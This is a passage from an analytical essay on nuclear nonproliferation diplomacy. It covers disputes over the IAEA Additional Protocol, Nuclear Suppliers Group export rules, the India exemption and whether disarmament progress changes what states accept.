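| A comprehensive agreement and a Protocol together are an "enhanced verification standard" | Sweden and the United Kingdom: call it the standard under Article III. Cameroon: call it a "framework" | Whether the NPT itself seems to require the Protocol |
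| States should conclude a Protocol "as soon as possible" | Argentina: remove what looked like a deadline. Cameroon: ask states only to "consider" it | Whether delay needs an excuse |

The Western states have a strong argument about detection. Japan pointed out that the IAEA can draw its broader conclusion only for a state with an Additional Protocol, and after Iraq it is hard to deny that the older agreements offer limited assurance about hidden sites. Saudi Arabia answered that the older agreements had worked for decades with very few cases of non-compliance, though that count includes only the cases that were discovered.

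Tying the standard to Article III is more doubtful. The United Kingdom wanted the text to describe the two agreements together as the standard "envisioned" in that article, but states negotiated the article almost thirty years before the Protocol existed. One can reasonably argue that inspectors need the Protocol to do the job Article III gives them, but that doesn't mean a state has already promised to accept it.

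Some of the arguments against the Western position were poor too. Russia, which sided with the Arab Group on much of this, claimed that checks on undeclared activities were not originally part of comprehensive agreements and came later, with the Additional Protocols. But the IAEA had demanded a special inspection in North Korea under a comprehensive agreement four years before its Board approved the model Protocol.

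Both sides also accepted or rejected IAEA texts as it suited them. Japan wanted the text to follow resolutions of the IAEA's General Conference, where all its member states meet, and complained that the word "voluntary" departed from them. Brazil had already argued that IAEA wording could not simply carry over into the NPT. The Arab Group quoted the resolutions when it agreed with them, but objected that Viet had moved a sentence from the preamble of one into the main text, where it would carry more weight. When France offered wording from the IAEA's safeguards glossary, Brazil rejected it outright because member states had never approved the glossary.

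Japan and Iran also each seem to favour linkage when it adds a condition to other states' rights. Japan called nonproliferation, disarmament and peaceful uses "a single interdependent whole" while arguing that the paragraphs on peaceful nuclear energy should mention safeguards. Iran, which normally insists on disarmament, replied that peaceful uses had no relationship with disarmament obligations.

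Argentina has closer ties with Washington under President Milei, and its delegates supported tougher language on Iran. But they still backed Brazil on the word "voluntary" and rejected references to a current verification standard. They gave no sign that Argentina was preparing to accept a Protocol without Brazil.

### How far inspectors may use their own judgement

The IAEA's state-level concept, which had worried Brazil in 2012 and 2013, raised a related fear that inspectors might in effect impose new duties on a country without its consent if they could plan their work around everything they knew about it.

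The Movement's safeguards paper quotes a resolution that the IAEA's General Conference adopted in 2018 to limit this. Under the resolution, the IAEA must consult closely with a state when it develops the inspection plan for that state, called a "state-level approach", and the state must agree on practical arrangements for any new inspection measure in the field. This gives the state some control over what inspectors do on its territory, but it does not stop analysts at the IAEA's headquarters from studying satellite images or drawing their own conclusions.

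In 2026, Russia proposed that member states should have to approve any serious change to the IAEA's safeguards system. It complained that the agency's staff had not adequately explained the reforms made over the past ten to fifteen years.

Delegates also argued about who may start a case. Viet's second revision asked governments to take any concerns about another state to the IAEA, with supporting information. Brazil and the Arab Group wanted to restore the 2010 wording, which mentions "evidence" as well as information and has the IAEA investigate before deciding on any action. In its 2025 paper, the Movement likewise insisted that IAEA inspectors must first report any non-compliance as a matter of fact.

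These demands protect a state from accusations based on a rival's intelligence reports, which can be wrong or dishonest. They could also slow a justified case. American satellite images helped expose North Korea in the early 1990s, and a government may be unwilling to show the IAEA everything behind its suspicion. Disarmament would not settle this argument, since a state could still fear biased inspectors in a world without nuclear weapons.

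### Members who disagree with each other

The Movement looks more united in its papers than at meetings. Malaysia welcomed the draft paragraphs on the Protocol as balanced, while Saudi Arabia wanted to delete one of them. Singapore asked for stronger wording on the IAEA's role. South Africa and Cuba wanted the paragraph on the right to nuclear energy to mention Article III, but Egypt objected that this would put a condition on the right.

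The Movement's members split most sharply over Iran. The United Arab Emirates supported a British proposal to mention the IAEA Board's finding that Iran was in non-compliance, while South Africa and Indonesia wanted the conference to express grave concern about the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. Iran even opposed a sentence stating that no action should undermine the IAEA's authority, although the Movement, to which it belongs, had written almost the same thing in its verification paper the year before.

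Some members also work with American allies on nonproliferation. Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates belong to the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative alongside Japan, Australia, Canada and Germany, and all of them put their names to its *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026).

These divisions matter less than one might expect, because the common position on the Protocol requires so little of the members. Members would find it far harder to agree on something demanding, such as refusing all new inspections until the five nuclear-weapon states disarmed.

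### How the five used consensus in 2026

Deciding by consensus favors states that prefer the status quo. On inspections these are usually the Movement's members, while on disarmament they are the nuclear-weapon states. The five nuclear-weapon states used this advantage in 2026, when, Arms Control Today reports, they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft despite disagreeing about much else.

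Viet cut the text from 93 main paragraphs in his second revision to 45 in the third, which he circulated on 21 May. According to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), which compares the two, he dropped all references to New START, the expired treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. In the second revision he had urged the five to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, including the "lowest feasible levels of alert", but in the third he only asked them to "explore voluntary measures". "Voluntary", the word Brazil had wanted for the Protocol, thus appeared in the disarmament section, where it made the request to the five less demanding.

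According to the United Nations, by the fourth revision the text no longer criticised the expansion of arsenals, and references to no first use of nuclear weapons had been dropped or weakened. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for disarmament, writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that the five nuclear-weapon states forced out any commitment to begin "negotiations on disarmament", or even to hold "urgent" discussions. The draft called instead for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". In *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the Arms Control Association points out that this is weaker than Article VI, which already obliges the five to negotiate. It also accuses them of intimidating other delegations, but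 gives no examples.

The non-nuclear-weapon states won a few concessions. Most parties insisted on keeping support for the test-ban treaty, despite American opposition. The five nuclear-weapon states would also have had to answer questions about their disarmament reports in person, each in its own session at future review conferences.

None of this took effect, because there was no final document. Viet said there were difficulties in more than one section, but that the sentence on Iran was "a very important reason" for the failure. The American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept the fourth revision. He then proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected, so the question sessions were not adopted either.

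This fits poorly with the view that linkage is leverage. If Brazil, Egypt and their partners meant to trade their consent for disarmament, they had an obvious reason to reject a draft stripped of disarmament commitments, but there is no sign that they blocked consensus. Ireland, speaking for Brazil, Egypt and the rest of the New Agenda Coalition, said afterwards that many non-nuclear-weapon states had shown "considerable flexibility" and that it would have expected more from the five nuclear-weapon states. The coalition seems to have been willing to accept rather little on disarmament.

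The failure left the 2010 document as the parties' latest agreed wording on the Protocol. They adopted neither the extra word Brazil wanted nor the new standard Japan and the United Kingdom wanted.

### Whether inspected sites are safe

A newer argument against accepting more inspection, unrelated to disarmament, is that inspection may not protect a state from attack. One reason to accept inspection is that it reassures potential enemies, but the United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, some of them under IAEA safeguards, in June 2025 and again in February and March 2026.

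South Africa said the conference should consider how the attacks affected the safeguards system as well as how Iran's conduct affected nonproliferation. Iran said there was a "legal vacuum" about how to inspect a bombed facility, and that inspectors would face unexploded munitions.

In the earlier model, this reduces s, the direct benefit of accepting. The state in the first row of that table accepted the Protocol because 6 was less than 7. If s fell from 3 to 1, the 7 would become 5 and the state would refuse, even though its views on disarmament and leverage had not changed. The burden of accepting, 6 in this example, might also rise, because a state with a Protocol declares more buildings, factories and plans and may fear that this information will reach an attacker. The Movement was already complaining in 2025 about leaks of confidential safeguards information.

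But Iran is a poor test of whether inspection protects a cooperative state. The IAEA's Board had found it in non-compliance, and the American delegate quoted the IAEA's 2025 conclusion that three undeclared locations were part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. More openness might have made the attacks harder to justify. Another state could conclude either that inspection won't protect it or that more openness would, probably depending on whether it has an enemy that would attack regardless. Brazil has little reason to worry about air strikes on Resende, while a government in the Middle East has much more.

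Disarmament by the five recognized nuclear-weapon states would not ease this worry unless it also made attacks less likely. A credible rule against bombing inspected sites would do more. Russia pressed hard for language against such attacks and cited earlier IAEA resolutions, though its own troops were occupying Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The final draft kept a general passage on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities but did not condemn the attacks on Iran.

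### The ban treaty as another outlet

States that were tired of consensus had already tried voting instead. In July 2017, a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The treaty, which bans possessing or using nuclear weapons, entered into force in January 2021. The nuclear-weapon states stayed away from the negotiations, so they could not weaken the text, but the treaty does not bind them because they have not joined it.

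The five nuclear-weapon states took no part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, so its safeguards clauses show how its supporters handled the Additional Protocol without them. Under Article 3, a state without nuclear weapons must at least keep the IAEA safeguards obligations it had when the treaty entered into force, and must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement if it has none. It therefore has to keep an Additional Protocol it already had, but need not accept one otherwise.

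Unlike the NPT, the ban treaty places stricter requirements on states that have had nuclear weapons than on states that never did. Article 4 requires states that give up the weapons to accept safeguards that provide credible assurance about undeclared as well as declared material and activities. In practice, this would require something like the Protocol.

Advocates of the Protocol can fairly complain that this missed a chance to make it universal. But the treaty shows that frustration over disarmament does not always lead states to withhold new commitments. Its parties took on a new legal obligation while the nuclear-weapon states were doing very little to disarm, and those with a Protocol gave up some of their freedom to abandon it. Most of them had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so this was a smaller concession than opening new sites to inspectors would have been for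 Brazil.

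## Resistance to export rules and limits on enrichment

The IAEA can apply an Additional Protocol only in a country that has accepted one, but a government that sells reactors or centrifuges can set conditions for its customers without anyone's consent. It can refuse to sell to any state without a Protocol, even if the buyer objects to that condition.

Refusal therefore gives a state less bargaining power over exports than over inspections. The state can still buy from other suppliers, decline to apply the suppliers' rules to its own exports, or stop NPT meetings from endorsing those rules. A few critics, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa but not Egypt, have more leverage because they are among the 48 governments participating in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group decides by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

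In the earlier model, a supplier's condition raises p, the penalty for refusing. The high-cost state refused the Protocol by 10 to 7. Suppose (again with invented figures) that refusing also meant losing a reactor worth 5. The state would then accept, by 12 to 10. But if another supplier offered a slightly worse reactor without the condition, refusing would add a loss of only 1, and the state would refuse by 10 to 8. Export conditions work well only if nearly every supplier imposes them. Suppliers therefore try to agree on them as a group, which gives each member a chance to weaken them.

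### The 1992 rule on full safeguards

The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of meetings that seven governments held in London from 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device made with technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Its early guidelines, which the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1992) reproduces, required IAEA safeguards only on the items sold and on certain plants that copied them. A country could therefore run an imported reactor under inspection while running a home-built plant without inspection.

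In April 1992, 27 governments met in Warsaw and closed this gap. According to the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), they agreed not to authorise nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it had an agreement in force with the IAEA covering all its peaceful nuclear activities, "current and future". They exempted existing contracts and allowed exceptional sales that an existing plant needed for safe operation.

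This condition met little resistance inside the NPT because the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states had already promised to accept full safeguards. The rule required nothing new of them and gave them an advantage over countries that had stayed out. A committee at the 1990 review conference had recommended it, and the parties endorsed it in 1995. Brazil had not yet joined the treaty, but it had already signed the Quadripartite Agreement.

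### President Bush's proposals in 2004

The next set of conditions would have applied to states that were keeping their promises. In his February speech, *Remarks at the National Defense University*, Bush (2004) described how a network run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He then argued that the NPT had a "loophole" that let a state build plants for enrichment or reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel), call them civilian, and acquire the means of making bomb material.

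Two of his seven proposals would have changed what buyers had to accept:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group would refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have "full-scale, functioning" plants. Exporters would ensure that states which renounced both activities could buy reactor fuel at reasonable cost.
- From 2005, only states that had signed an Additional Protocol could import equipment for their civilian nuclear programmes.

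Any state could meet the condition about the Protocol by signing one, but a state without enrichment plants could not meet the other condition, however well it behaved, because suppliers would judge it by what it had already built. The NPT's 1967 cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states is similar. Brazil's plant at Resende was not yet operating, so it might not have counted as "full-scale, functioning".

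The United States had not ratified its own Protocol at the time. Bush used the same speech to urge the Senate to approve it.

The Los Angeles Times (2004) called the requirement to keep buying fuel abroad the most controversial of the proposals. Supporters argued that developing countries would waste money making their own fuel and had no need to do so unless they wanted bombs. The point about money is probably right for a country with one or two reactors, but it does not address a government's fear of depending on a few foreign sellers, any of which might cut it off during a dispute. In the subtitle of *The Bush Proposals*, Lucas raised the possibility that the plan would create a "sanctioned nuclear cartel". The plan would have protected existing producers from new competitors, whatever Bush's motive.

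Abdenur, Brazil's ambassador in Washington, replied partly by changing the subject to disarmament. According to the Wilson Center, he argued that the Bush administration's Nuclear Posture Review, which stressed that nuclear weapons were still useful, seemed to erode the American commitment under Article VI. This was a fair criticism, but an odd reply to the claim that enrichment plants are dangerous, since the plants are no safer when the nuclear-weapon states break their promises.

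### The clause that suited Brazil and Argentina

The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted neither of Bush's proposals in its original form. Its members argued for seven years about how to tighten a guideline that only told them to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and reached agreement at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in June 2011. *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs 2011) describes the result as a patchwork compromise. Some members wanted above all to stop the technology from spreading, while others feared discrimination by the countries that do nearly all the world's commercial fuel processing.

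The new text appears in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), a later edition of the guidelines. It drops the idea of judging buyers by the plants they already have. Instead, a buyer must be an NPT party in full compliance, have no serious safeguards breach outstanding, and control its own exports. The buyer must also give the supplier assurances about peaceful use and physical protection, and follow international safety standards. A country that has never enriched uranium could meet all of these conditions.

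The guidelines then add a condition about inspection. Suppliers should sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to a state that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and one of the following:

- "an Additional Protocol based on the Model Additional Protocol"
- or, "pending this", "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", which can include "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials" that the IAEA's Board has approved

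The regional arrangement is ABACC, the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other. Brazil had worked to get ABACC into the text. In a US diplomatic cable republished by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, the Brazilian official Santiago Mourão said he was in frequent contact with Richard Goorevich of the US National Nuclear Security Administration about the American proposal on enrichment and reprocessing. He said Brazil's concern was how to make clear that the proposal covered its existing arrangement with Argentina and the IAEA.

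The Carnegie Endowment (2010) quoted a draft of the clause that would have accepted either a Protocol in force or a regional arrangement which "operates to achieve the same objective". In the final version, the negotiators removed the claim that the two have the same objective and inserted "pending this". Brazil and Argentina kept their exception, but the text now implies that they will eventually accept a Protocol, though it sets no date.

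Each side could therefore describe the result as it wished. On the day the meeting closed, Brazil's Ministério das Relações Exteriores announced that the group had recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as an "alternative criterion" to the Protocol. In *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich deny that the suppliers considered the two equivalent. They read "pending this" as expressing hope that both countries would conclude Protocols, or at least adopt the most important parts of one. Goorevich was by then chairing the committee that handles the group's guidelines, so he was defending a text he had helped to negotiate. But his reading fits the wording better than the ministry's does, because an alternative that applies only until a Protocol is concluded is closer to a waiver.

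Jonas and his co-authors also explain why the suppliers gave up little by making an exception for Argentina and Brazil. Both countries already had enrichment and reprocessing technology, and nobody had ever raised a problem with their joint inspections. Jonas and his co-authors add that the group might not have the same confidence in a similar arrangement elsewhere. The word "including" in the clause leaves room for other kinds of safeguards agreement, but a state like Egypt, with neither a Protocol nor a regional inspectorate, would be unwise to rely on it.

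Brazil secured a rule under which its refusal of the Protocol does not count against it, but the practical value is uncertain. Its foreign ministry expected greater access to technology, but the same guidelines tell suppliers to avoid, as far as practicable, transferring the know-how behind established enrichment methods. Suppliers should also sell equipment on terms that prevent the buyer from copying it, and seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20%. Brazil wants to develop its own technology, so it has limited use for machines it may not copy.

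### What Article IV entitles a state to

The Non-Aligned Movement's case against export restrictions rests on Article IV, and the Movement submits papers on the subject as regularly as it does on safeguards. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists one on the "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The argument has roughly four steps:

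1. Article IV recognises this right for all parties, "without discrimination".
2. It says that they must exercise the right in conformity with Articles I and II, which forbid them to spread or acquire nuclear weapons, and it sets no other condition.
3. A non-nuclear-weapon state with full safeguards already lets the IAEA check that it is complying.
4. A supplier that demands more is therefore adding a condition that the treaty does not contain, and the buyer had no say in it.

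The parties also promised one another the "fullest possible exchange" of technology, so a supplier cannot simply say that a buyer's right to develop nuclear energy is none of its concern.

Some of the suppliers' defenders answer that the words "in conformity" have had too little attention. The Heritage Foundation's *President Bush's Global Nonproliferation Policy* argued that Bush was finally giving them a meaning, since a country that wants nuclear power doesn't need plants that can also produce bomb material. The Vienna Group of Ten, made up of eleven mostly European governments, makes a milder version of the argument. Its *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024) accepts the inalienable right but says that states must exercise it in conformity with Article III as well, and calls compliance with the treaty's verification requirements a precondition for cooperation. Article III covers safeguards,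 so naming it invites an argument about which safeguards it requires. This helps explain why Egypt objected in 2026 when other delegations wanted to mention it beside the right to nuclear energy.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group itself replies mostly with facts about its conduct. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group maintains that:

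- its members have refused listed items to few NPT parties
- almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards
- each government decides on its own export licences, and the group takes no collective decisions on them
- most members import nuclear items too, and must give the same assurances as everyone else

This record is better than the word "cartel" suggests. However, a count of refusals omits buyers who never applied because they expected to fail, and sales that went ahead on conditions the buyer resented. The group acknowledges the complaint that it has imposed requirements on states that took no part in setting them, and says it understands the reasons for this concern, but it has not offered those states a vote.

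The treaty's text alone does not settle this argument. Article IV does not mention enrichment, and a right to develop a technology is not obviously a right to buy it from a particular seller. The Movement's argument seems much stronger against Bush's proposal on enrichment than against a requirement to have a Protocol. Bush's proposal would deny enrichment technology to states because they did not already have it, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "without discrimination". Requiring a Protocol is easier to defend because every buyer can meet the condition by signing one, although this puts pressure on states to accept an agreement that is meant to be voluntary.

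South Africa pressed the case from inside the suppliers' group. Pretorius, a political scientist at the University of the Western Cape, describes its diplomacy as an effort to expose what she calls the "politics of denial", or at least to limit its effects on South Africa and other members of the Movement. Under the guidelines, the special rules on enrichment must now be consistent with Article IV and "may not abrogate the rights of States meeting the criteria". This is a concession in principle, but the suppliers wrote the criteria, and each may still take into account "any relevant factors" at its own discretion.

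### Guaranteed fuel and the fear of losing the right to enrich

If a state could always buy fuel, it would have less reason to build an enrichment plant. Since at least 1992, suppliers have been supposed to encourage any state that wants such a plant to accept instead one that is multinational or involves the supplier. An international fuel reserve would go further by protecting countries whose supplier cut them off for political reasons.

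Many developing countries distrusted these ideas. Bush had offered reliable fuel only to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, so developing countries had grounds to suspect that other offers would carry the same condition. Even an unconditional offer might be used against them later, because once a dependable reserve existed, suppliers could argue, as Bush largely had already, that nobody without an enrichment plant needed one and that anyone who still wanted one must have bad intentions. Egypt expressed the same worry in 2007 when it complained that fuel exporters wanted buyers to give up enrichment.

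In December 2010 the IAEA's Board voted 28 to 0 to create a bank of low-enriched uranium, with Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstaining. Because the Board can decide by majority, the six could not have blocked the bank.

The bank does not require its customers to renounce enrichment, and the Board stated that the bank would not affect any state's right to produce its own fuel. Suspicion of the earlier proposals probably helped secure these terms, because a bank that demanded renunciation would have driven away many of the countries it was meant to serve. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa may have abstained because they expected the pressure to give up enrichment to return in some other form. They also needed the bank less than most states did, since all three had worked on enrichment.

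### The exemption for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its 1992 full-safeguards rule for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India could not meet the rule because it was a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT and kept its military plants closed to inspectors. The United States had agreed in July 2005 to seek civil nuclear cooperation with India, which required the other suppliers to change the rules.

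They adopted a policy statement that allows sales to Indian civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. According to the suppliers' account in the IAEA circular of 2026, they took note of several Indian steps and commitments:

- separating civilian facilities from military ones and concluding a safeguards agreement for the civilian ones
- promising to sign an Additional Protocol
- strengthening export controls and following the group's guidelines
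- supporting limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology
- continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests and working towards a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement called this a reward for staying out of the treaty, and it is easy to see why. Non-nuclear-weapon states regarded access to technology as part of what they got for renouncing nuclear weapons. India got the access while keeping its weapons and choosing which facilities to open. The exemption also sat badly with the principles that the NPT's parties had adopted in 1995. These called for new supplies to depend on full safeguards and on a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons, and India offered neither. (India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, though not to the group of NPT parties within it that submits papers to treaty meetings.)

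Defenders of the exemption could reply that India had no obligations under the treaty, so each facility it opened was a gain for inspectors. That is true, but the complaint is that having promised nothing let India win valuable concessions for a partial promise, while countries that had already promised everything had little left to bargain with.

India still cannot buy enrichment and reprocessing technology, because the 2011 text allows transfers only to NPT parties. Brazil, which is a party, can in principle buy it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the Nuclear Suppliers Group has also repeatedly rejected India's applications for membership because India is outside the NPT. Pakistan has been rejected for the same reason.

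The exemption may be the largest concession that any state discussed so far has won by withholding. India won it because it had a large market to offer and a powerful government wanted its friendship, rather than by waiting for others to disarm. It had also gone without most nuclear trade for many years beforehand. Brazil and South Africa, both members of the group in 2008, could each have blocked the decision but did not.

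### How far the rules moved

The guidelines of 2016 are much milder than what Bush had asked for.

| Bush's proposal in 2004 | Guidelines in 2016 |
|---|---|
| No enrichment or reprocessing technology for states without working plants | Any NPT party that meets the criteria is eligible, but each supplier may still say no |
| An Additional Protocol before a state can import any nuclear equipment | A Protocol for enrichment and reprocessing technology only, with the exception that covers Brazil and Argentina |
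| Reliable fuel for states that renounce enrichment and reprocessing | Suppliers encourage states to buy fuel on the market, with no renunciation |

The suppliers' common guidelines still require only a comprehensive safeguards agreement for the sale of an ordinary reactor, though any supplier may ask for more. Russia could therefore sell Egypt four reactors without breaking them. In 2024 the Vienna Group of Ten was still urging governments to make the Additional Protocol a condition of new supplies, which would have been unnecessary if the suppliers had already agreed to require it.

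The Zangger Committee, an older group of 39 suppliers that interprets the NPT's clause on exports, has changed its rules even less. In a paper published by the United Nations (2005), its members said they were discussing full safeguards and the Additional Protocol as possible conditions of supply. The three basic conditions that the Zangger Committee (2026) set out for this year's review conference include neither.

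Resistance by developing countries is only part of the explanation. Suppliers also want to sell reactors, and a rule that excluded Egypt or Brazil would have lost them customers. Commercial interest and the Article IV argument were both reasons to oppose such a rule, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Critics had less success when they could only argue. NPT review conferences have avoided endorsing the suppliers' groups by name in their final documents, and in 2000 a working group failed to agree on a text that mentioned the Zangger Committee. The suppliers carried on because they did not need the endorsement. States outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group still have no vote on its rules, and India still has its exemption from them.

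None of the changes concerned nuclear arsenals. Less than three years after Brazil made disarmament its condition for accepting additions to the NPT, it joined a consensus that made the Additional Protocol the normal condition for buying enrichment technology. The guidelines are not legally binding and do not amend the treaty, so Brazil did not strictly contradict itself. But it could have vetoed a restriction on other non-nuclear-weapon states, and it used its bargaining power to obtain an exception for itself and Argentina.

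## Whether progress on disarmament changes what states accept

When the Nuclear Suppliers Group offered Brazil an exception, Brazil took it without waiting for anyone to disarm. Brazil may still have meant what it said about the Additional Protocol. A government that promises to accept more inspection after disarmament is predicting its own conduct. If the prediction is true, the nuclear-weapon states can get wider inspection by disarming; otherwise they should not expect much in return, though they may still owe disarmament under Article VI.

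### Knopf's five families of explanation

American specialists have argued over this prediction for decades. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, complained that both sides treated the answer as obvious. He tried to list every argument for and against what he called the "linkage hypothesis" to work out what evidence would bear on each.

The Belfer Center's summary for policymakers, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, separates direct links from indirect ones. In a direct link, the conduct of a nuclear-weapon state prompts another state to seek nuclear weapons. In an indirect link, slow disarmament makes other states unwilling to help enforce nonproliferation, which helps the few that do want weapons. Refusing an Additional Protocol mostly involves indirect links, because a state can refuse one without wanting nuclear weapons.

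Most critics of the hypothesis say there is no link. Some predict that American disarmament would have the opposite effect, frightening allies who rely on American protection into building their own weapons.

Knopf groups the arguments into five families. Applied to the Additional Protocol, they suggest looking for different things:

| Family | Why disarmament might matter | Why it might not | What one would expect to see if it did |
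|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The state fears one of the five nuclear-weapon states | It fears a neighbour instead | States threatened by one of the five accept more inspection as that arsenal shrinks |
| Institutions | NPT parties trade concessions with one another | They judge each proposal separately | Movement on disarmament and inspection at the same meetings |
| Norms | A broken promise weakens other promises | The norm against spreading weapons stands by itself | States accept new duties after the five keep specific promises |
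| Domestic politics | Disarmament helps officials who favour the Protocol win the argument at home | A navy or nuclear industry has the last word | Ministers cite disarmament when they ask legislators to ratify |
| Psychology | Leaders resent unequal treatment | They weigh costs and benefits coolly | States refuse even when accepting would benefit them |

Concern about a regional rival can be hard to distinguish from concern about the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states because, as Knopf points out, the rival may be one of the five. Indian officials often cite China's weapons as a reason for India's own. Egypt's rival, Israel, is outside the treaty, so even deep cuts by the five would do little for Egypt's security.

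Knopf then argues that, since neither side's arguments hold everywhere, some linkage probably exists and its strength varies with the circumstances. This is correct but establishes little, because a single country responding to disarmament would make it true.

He considers fairness, which is the reciprocity complaint again, the strongest reason to expect a link. Psychologists have found that people react strongly to unfair treatment, so some governments might withhold cooperation even though they would be worse off if more states acquired the bomb.

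Resentment seems a plausible explanation for how a diplomat acts in a tense meeting, but a less obvious one for a position that Brazil has kept under five presidents. Resentment can shape a government's policy, but by then ministries may have other reasons to keep the policy, as Brazil's probably do.

Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for nonproliferation, but that the effect would probably be modest and would not solve the regime's other problems. He is less worried that disarmament would undermine nonproliferation by weakening allies' trust in American security guarantees. In his research on those guarantees, he found that allies judged American promises mainly by their relations with Washington and the extent of defence cooperation, and less by the size of the arsenal.

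The effect of disarmament progress depends largely on what counts as a sign of commitment. Critics often point out that the United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War arsenals without any noticeable reward. Knopf answers that non-nuclear-weapon states care less about the number of weapons than about whether the five nuclear-weapon states intend to keep them indefinitely. He suggests judging the five by the thirteen steps they accepted in 2000, and thinks a US Senate vote to ratify the test-ban treaty would be an especially strong signal.

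The parties agreed on the thirteen steps long before Knopf wrote, so he was not inventing a new standard to rescue the hypothesis from inconvenient evidence. The US Senate has never approved the test ban treaty, so nobody knows what the holdouts would have done if it had.

### What Washington did in 2009 and 2010

The nearest thing to a test began in April 2009, when President Obama promised in Prague to seek a world without nuclear weapons. A good account of what followed comes from someone who thought it would achieve little. Christopher Ford had represented the Bush administration on nonproliferation. In October 2010, Ford (2010), in *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, set out what the new policy had and had not changed:

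| Subject | What the Obama administration had done | What had not changed |
|---|---|---|
| US and Russian arsenals | Signed a new treaty with Russia | The cuts were small, and the Senate had not yet approved them |
| Policy on using nuclear weapons | Modified it slightly | It still rejected a promise of no first use, and taking weapons off alert |
| Production of weapons material | Renewed American support for a treaty to end it | The negotiating body in Geneva was still deadlocked |
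| Nuclear tests | Supported the test-ban treaty | Senate approval looked unlikely |
| Abolition | Endorsed it as a goal | It opposed a timetable and a treaty banning the weapons |
| Weapons laboratories and factories | | It had recommitted to modernising them |

The Senate approved New START, the treaty with Russia, that December. But according to Ford, the treaty left deployed warheads only slightly below the low end of the range in President Bush's 2002 treaty.

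In return, the United States got a successful review conference in May 2010. The parties adopted a final document for the first time in ten years and encouraged states to accept the Protocol, but left the decision to each state.

Ford thought the document went no further against proliferation than the one from 2000, and it did not mention the crisis over Iran. He mainly noticed what the United States had conceded on disarmament and the Middle East. He therefore saw the document as another case of the United States making concessions in the hope of future cooperation.

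None of the three holdouts discussed so far moved. Brazil kept its 2008 condition, and Argentina stayed with Brazil. Egypt had just won the promise of a conference on a Middle East zone, and still refused the Protocol. In June 2010 the Security Council voted on new sanctions against Iran, and Brazil, then a member, voted against them. (It had just helped to negotiate a deal with Iran, so it had a particular reason to object.)

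The sanctions passed anyway, which Ford attributes to Iran's conduct rather than Obama's speeches. Iran's government had been caught building a secret enrichment plant near Qom and had rejected an offer of foreign fuel in October 2009. Russia and China voted for the sanctions, but neither showed any interest in abolishing nuclear weapons, so Obama could hardly have won them over by promising to do so. Ford's argument is convincing for Russia and China, but it applies less to the council's non-nuclear members.

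Ford also lists problems that the new policy did not affect. Syria was still obstructing the IAEA's investigation of a reactor destroyed in 2007. The United Arab Emirates had promised not to make its own fissile material, but other states refused to follow its example. Saudi Arabia said it wanted to enrich uranium.

### Whether this was a fair test

Ford says that other countries gave little in return for Obama's disarmament policy, but he also says, with some relief, that the policy changed rather little. These arguments do not fit together very well, because if the policy changed little, the weak response is unsurprising. A Brazilian official could reasonably have said that Brazil's condition had not been met, since the United States was still modernising its weapons and had not ratified the test ban.

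Ford anticipated this reply and called it "intellectually dishonest". He argued that as long as any warheads remain, somebody can blame a lack of cooperation on them. He had heard senior diplomats, including Sergio Duarte of Brazil and Abdul Minty of South Africa, say that earlier cuts had brought no benefit because the nuclear powers had made them for the wrong reasons. A state that demands the right motives as well as the right actions can always avoid keeping its side of the deal.

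This is a good objection to a condition like Brazil's, which asks for "progress" and doesn't say how much. It is a weaker objection to a condition that names a step in advance. If Brazil had promised to accept the Protocol within two years of the test ban's entry into force, everyone could have checked whether it did. (Minty was also an odd example. South Africa had accepted a Protocol in 2002, whatever he thought of American motives.)

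Ford may also have been judging too early. He spoke eighteen months after Prague, and Mexico took seven years to bring its Protocol into force after signing it. The holdouts have not changed their position after sixteen years, but the nuclear-weapon states have done little in that time to encourage them.

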